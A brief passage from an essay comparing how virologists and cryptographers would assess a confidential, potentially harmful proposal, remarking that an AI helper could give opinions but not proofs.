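A panel of virologists who received such a proposal in confidence would therefore have a harder task than the cryptographers, who could take the theorem as proved and spend their two weeks on what it meant for real systems. The virologists would have to estimate whether the idea works and how much harm it could do. An AI helper that knew more than they did could give its opinion on both questions, but it couldn't prove its answers.
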